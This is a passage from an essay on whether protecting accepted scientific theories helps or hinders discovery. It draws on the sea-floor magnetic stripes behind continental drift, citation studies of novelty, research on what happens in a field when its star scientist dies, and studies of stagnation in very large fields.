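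The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor. In the 1950s, ships towing magnetic instruments off the west coast of North America mapped long stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, which nobody could explain. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, geophysicists at Cambridge, proposed an explanation based on a recent idea that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, hardens and moves outwards on both sides. As the rock cools, it is magnetised in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Because the field reverses from time to time, the sea floor should have matching stripes on either side of a ridge.

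Researchers could also use the stripes to measure how fast the sea floor moves. If rock that hardened during a reversal 780,000 years ago now lies 16 kilometres from the ridge, the sea floor there has moved about 2 centimetres a year. By 1966 surveys had found symmetrical stripes whose widths matched the dates of reversals known from rocks on land. Most specialists changed their minds within a few years.

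Resistance to drift did some harm. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea about the stripes as Vine and Matthews early in 1963, but two journals rejected his paper. The rejections did science little harm, because Vine and Matthews published their paper that September. The harm over the previous fifty years is harder to estimate. Even supporters of drift could not have mapped the stripes in 1930, since the instruments came out of wartime work on detecting submarines.

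But an active critic of fixed continents could have done other work at that time. More people could have joined Du Toit, who was already comparing rocks on the two sides of the South Atlantic. They could also have developed Holmes's mechanism or studied the magnetism of old rocks on land, which British physicists took up seriously only in the 1950s. Nobody can say how much time was lost. Such work could plausibly have brought the change forward by years, though not by half a century. Protecting the accepted view therefore did harm, and the persistence that helped came from the minority who kept the rival theory alive.

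### What scientists gain from novelty

Researchers can avoid some of the selection problem by analysing millions of papers at once. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans set out to measure the tension between tradition and innovation that Kuhn had described in Utah. The final version came out in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015 (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015), but the figures here are from the 2013 version.

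One study used about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers and treated two chemicals as linked if the same paper dealt with both. Of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8 per cent repeated a link already published, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

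Novel papers received more citations on average, but novel projects presumably fail more often. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often novel projects would have to succeed to receive as many citations on average as conservative ones, counting failures as zero. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for an invented case in which 80 per cent of conservative projects lead to a paper.

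| Type of project | Average citations per paper | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| At least one new link, no new chemical | 11.00 | 61% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that novel projects succeed this often, and conclude that a scientist who wanted only citations should usually choose the conservative project. They could not check the success rate, because failed projects leave no abstracts. They also found that winners of 137 prizes had published more new chemicals, and more new links within established clusters of chemicals, than other scientists. They suggest that some people risk novel projects in the hope of such recognition. But prize winners may have had better laboratories, and nobody knows how many equally bold scientists won nothing.

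The study by Foster and colleagues supports Kuhn's claim that most research stays close to what is already known. It is less useful for judging whether that is good, because a chemist can link two known substances for the first time without doubting any accepted theory. Most of the novelty they counted could therefore be normal science by Kuhn's definition.

Other work suggests that tradition and novelty are most valuable together. *Density, asymmetry and citation dynamics in scientific literature* (2025) describes a 2013 study by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, who found that the papers with the greatest impact combined earlier work in both conventional and unusual ways. A scientist interviewed by Inside Science about related research by Evans doubted that innovation is always best and said that gradual progress may sometimes matter more. But he thought that very little truly innovative research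 could get past a review panel of 30 well-established people.

Scientists also neglect promising topics that they have the means to study. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018) found that this was true of many human genes. The possible reasons it lists include how much people already know about a gene, the supply of laboratory materials and the career prospects of junior researchers, none of which requires commitment to a theory.

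### When a leading scientist dies

In *Structure*, Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Among 12,935 elite researchers in the United States, they found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these people had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading figures had lived.

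Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields developed in much the same way. Afterwards, the dead scientist's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published about 9 per cent more. The increase came mainly from people who had previously done little or no work in that subfield. It was greatest among the most influential papers, with the number that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations rising by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

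Few of the 452 could have kept the newcomers out directly. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. The increase was about 13 per cent when the dead scientist had more citations than the median, and only about 4 per cent, which could be chance, when they had fewer. It also seemed smaller where the dead scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels, though this comparison was less certain.

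This is some of the best evidence that deference can hold research back, because the timing of a death has little to do with the quality of anyone's ideas. But outsiders deferred to a person, which Toulmin called magisterial authority, and not necessarily to a theory. The newcomers were also doing normal science, since they mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions, using more recent ideas from elsewhere, and did not usually overturn what its members believed.

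Azoulay and colleagues note that researchers who tested Planck's remark against actual revolutions found little evidence that established scientists accept new paradigms more slowly than novices. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the summary of a 2015 version of their paper that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". The 2019 version gives reasons to be cautious about the overall harm. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The results may also not apply to fields such as particle physics, where large teams share very expensive equipment.

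### Very large fields

A field can also get stuck without anyone deferring to a leader. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on the well-known ones, and that so many new ideas compete for attention that none spreads.

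As expected, citations became more concentrated as the field grew. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent. The list of leading papers was also more stable in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the following year's list, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

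They also measured disruption, counting a paper as disruptive if most of the later papers that cited it did not cite the earlier work it relied on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49 per cent of papers were disruptive, compared with 13 per cent in fields with 100,000.

The disruption figures are easy to misread because they depend on how many references papers contain. Suppose each later paper citing a given paper has a 3 per cent chance of also citing any one of that paper's references. If the given paper has 20 references, a later paper citing it has about a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of citing none of them, so the given paper will probably count as disruptive. If it has 40 references, the chance drops to about 30 per cent and it probably will not count as disruptive, though its ideas could be just as original.

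Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes for their results. In their supplementary material, they consider whether a small new field might explore various approaches until it settles on a fruitful set of ideas, and then grow because those ideas are fruitful. This explanation is very close to Kuhn's account of how a science matures, and if it is right, a stable list of leading papers is a sign of success. Field size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, which counts against this explanation but does not exclude it.

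The fields Chu and Evans studied are much larger than Kuhn's communities. A subject with 100,000 papers a year contains many groups of a hundred or so specialists, and some of these might be changing quickly while the whole subject's most-cited papers stay the same. Citing a famous paper does not show commitment to a theory either, since many famous papers describe laboratory or statistical methods. Chu and Evans found that even veteran researchers cited the leading papers more often as their field grew, which suggests that an overload of papers can entrench ideas without a dogmatic education.

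### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures whether protected theories yield more discoveries than criticised ones. Researchers can use a database of papers to count new chemicals, newcomers and citations, but not to tell whether scientists would have given up a theory if the evidence had turned against it. A scientist who doubts a theory and one who is sure of it may publish the same measurement and cite the same sources.

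To make the comparison, a researcher would have to list the anomalies that scientists were discussing in, say, 1980, before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list would include the missing solar neutrinos and many discrepancies that people have since forgotten. The researcher would then have to record how willing each field was to fund and publish rivals to its theory, and count the discoveries that followed. This would deal with the selection problem, but scientists are also more likely to protect a theory that already works well, and such a theory might lead to more discoveries whether they protected it or not. Funders could get closer to an answer by taking a set of comparable fields and paying people to develop rivals to the ruling theory in some of them, chosen at random.
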